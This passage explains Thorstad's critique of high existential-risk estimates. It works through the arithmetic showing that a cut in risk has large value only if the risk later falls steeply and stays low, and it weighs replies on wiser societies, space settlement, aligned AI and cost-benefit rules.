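Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century (0.02 × 5 = 0.1). This value doesn't depend on how high the risk is, because a higher risk gives a plan more to remove but shortens the expected future. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century.

Now suppose that the risk is 20% this century but *q* = 0.01% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth *v* / *q*, or 10,000 centuries, and the same cut is worth

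*f* × *r* × *v* / *q* = 0.1 × 0.2 × 10,000*v* = 200*v*

That is 2,000 times as much, for the same plan and the same reduction. The depth of the fall matters a great deal. If later risk fell only to 1%, the cut would be worth two centuries. The date matters too:

| Centuries at 20% before the risk falls to 0.01% | Value of the cut, in centuries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 160 |
| 5 | 82 |
| 10 | 27 |
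| 20 | 3 |
| The risk never falls | 0.1 |

Anyone who believes that the present risk of catastrophe is high and that reducing it has astronomical value must also assume that the risk will soon fall a long way and stay low permanently.

### Whether the risk will fall

Some people expect the danger to fall. Carl Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord saw the present as an unusually dangerous period, in which humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom not to. If humanity gains that wisdom, the danger should pass. Others think that settling other planets would protect humanity from a disaster on any one planet, or that richer societies will spend more on safety. People who expect powerful AI add that an aligned AI could guard against most other threats.

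Thorstad finds these arguments too weak to support a fall by a factor of 2,000. People may become wiser, but he sees little reason to expect this to happen so quickly or help so much. Settlements on Mars would help against an asteroid, but much less against a hostile AI that could follow people there, and self-sufficient settlements may be centuries away. Rich societies may still spend too little on safety, because each country pays for its own precautions while the whole world benefits. New inventions could also bring new dangers. The argument from AI also relies on the technology that many pessimists consider the main source of the risk.

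One reply is that nobody needs to be confident that the risk will fall. Someone who gives the fall a 1% chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%, should value the cut at about 2.1 centuries (0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 0.1), which is 21 times the pessimistic figure of 0.1. The arithmetic is correct, but almost all of that value comes from a possibility the person considers very unlikely. A critic who distrusts decisions based on such unlikely possibilities could accept all the inputs and still reject the conclusion.

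Another reply is that later centuries may be worth more than this one. If the risk stayed at 20% and the second century were worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the cut would be worth half of this century's value. That is five times the original result but still far below 200.

A plan may also have lasting effects. If it cut the risk from 20% to 18% in every century, it would be worth about 0.56 centuries. The slowdown in Amodei's plan could have lasting effects only if researchers learned something about alignment that kept protecting people long after it ended.

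A tenth of a century's value is also large by ordinary standards. Cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 18% would prevent 160 million expected deaths among people now alive. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the usual cost-benefit rules can justify much more government spending on catastrophe prevention, even counting only the present generation. At £2 million for each death prevented, this reduction in risk would be worth £320 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Nearly any prevention plan would pass that test, so a government would do better to question the 20% estimate and the claim that the plan cuts it by a tenth.
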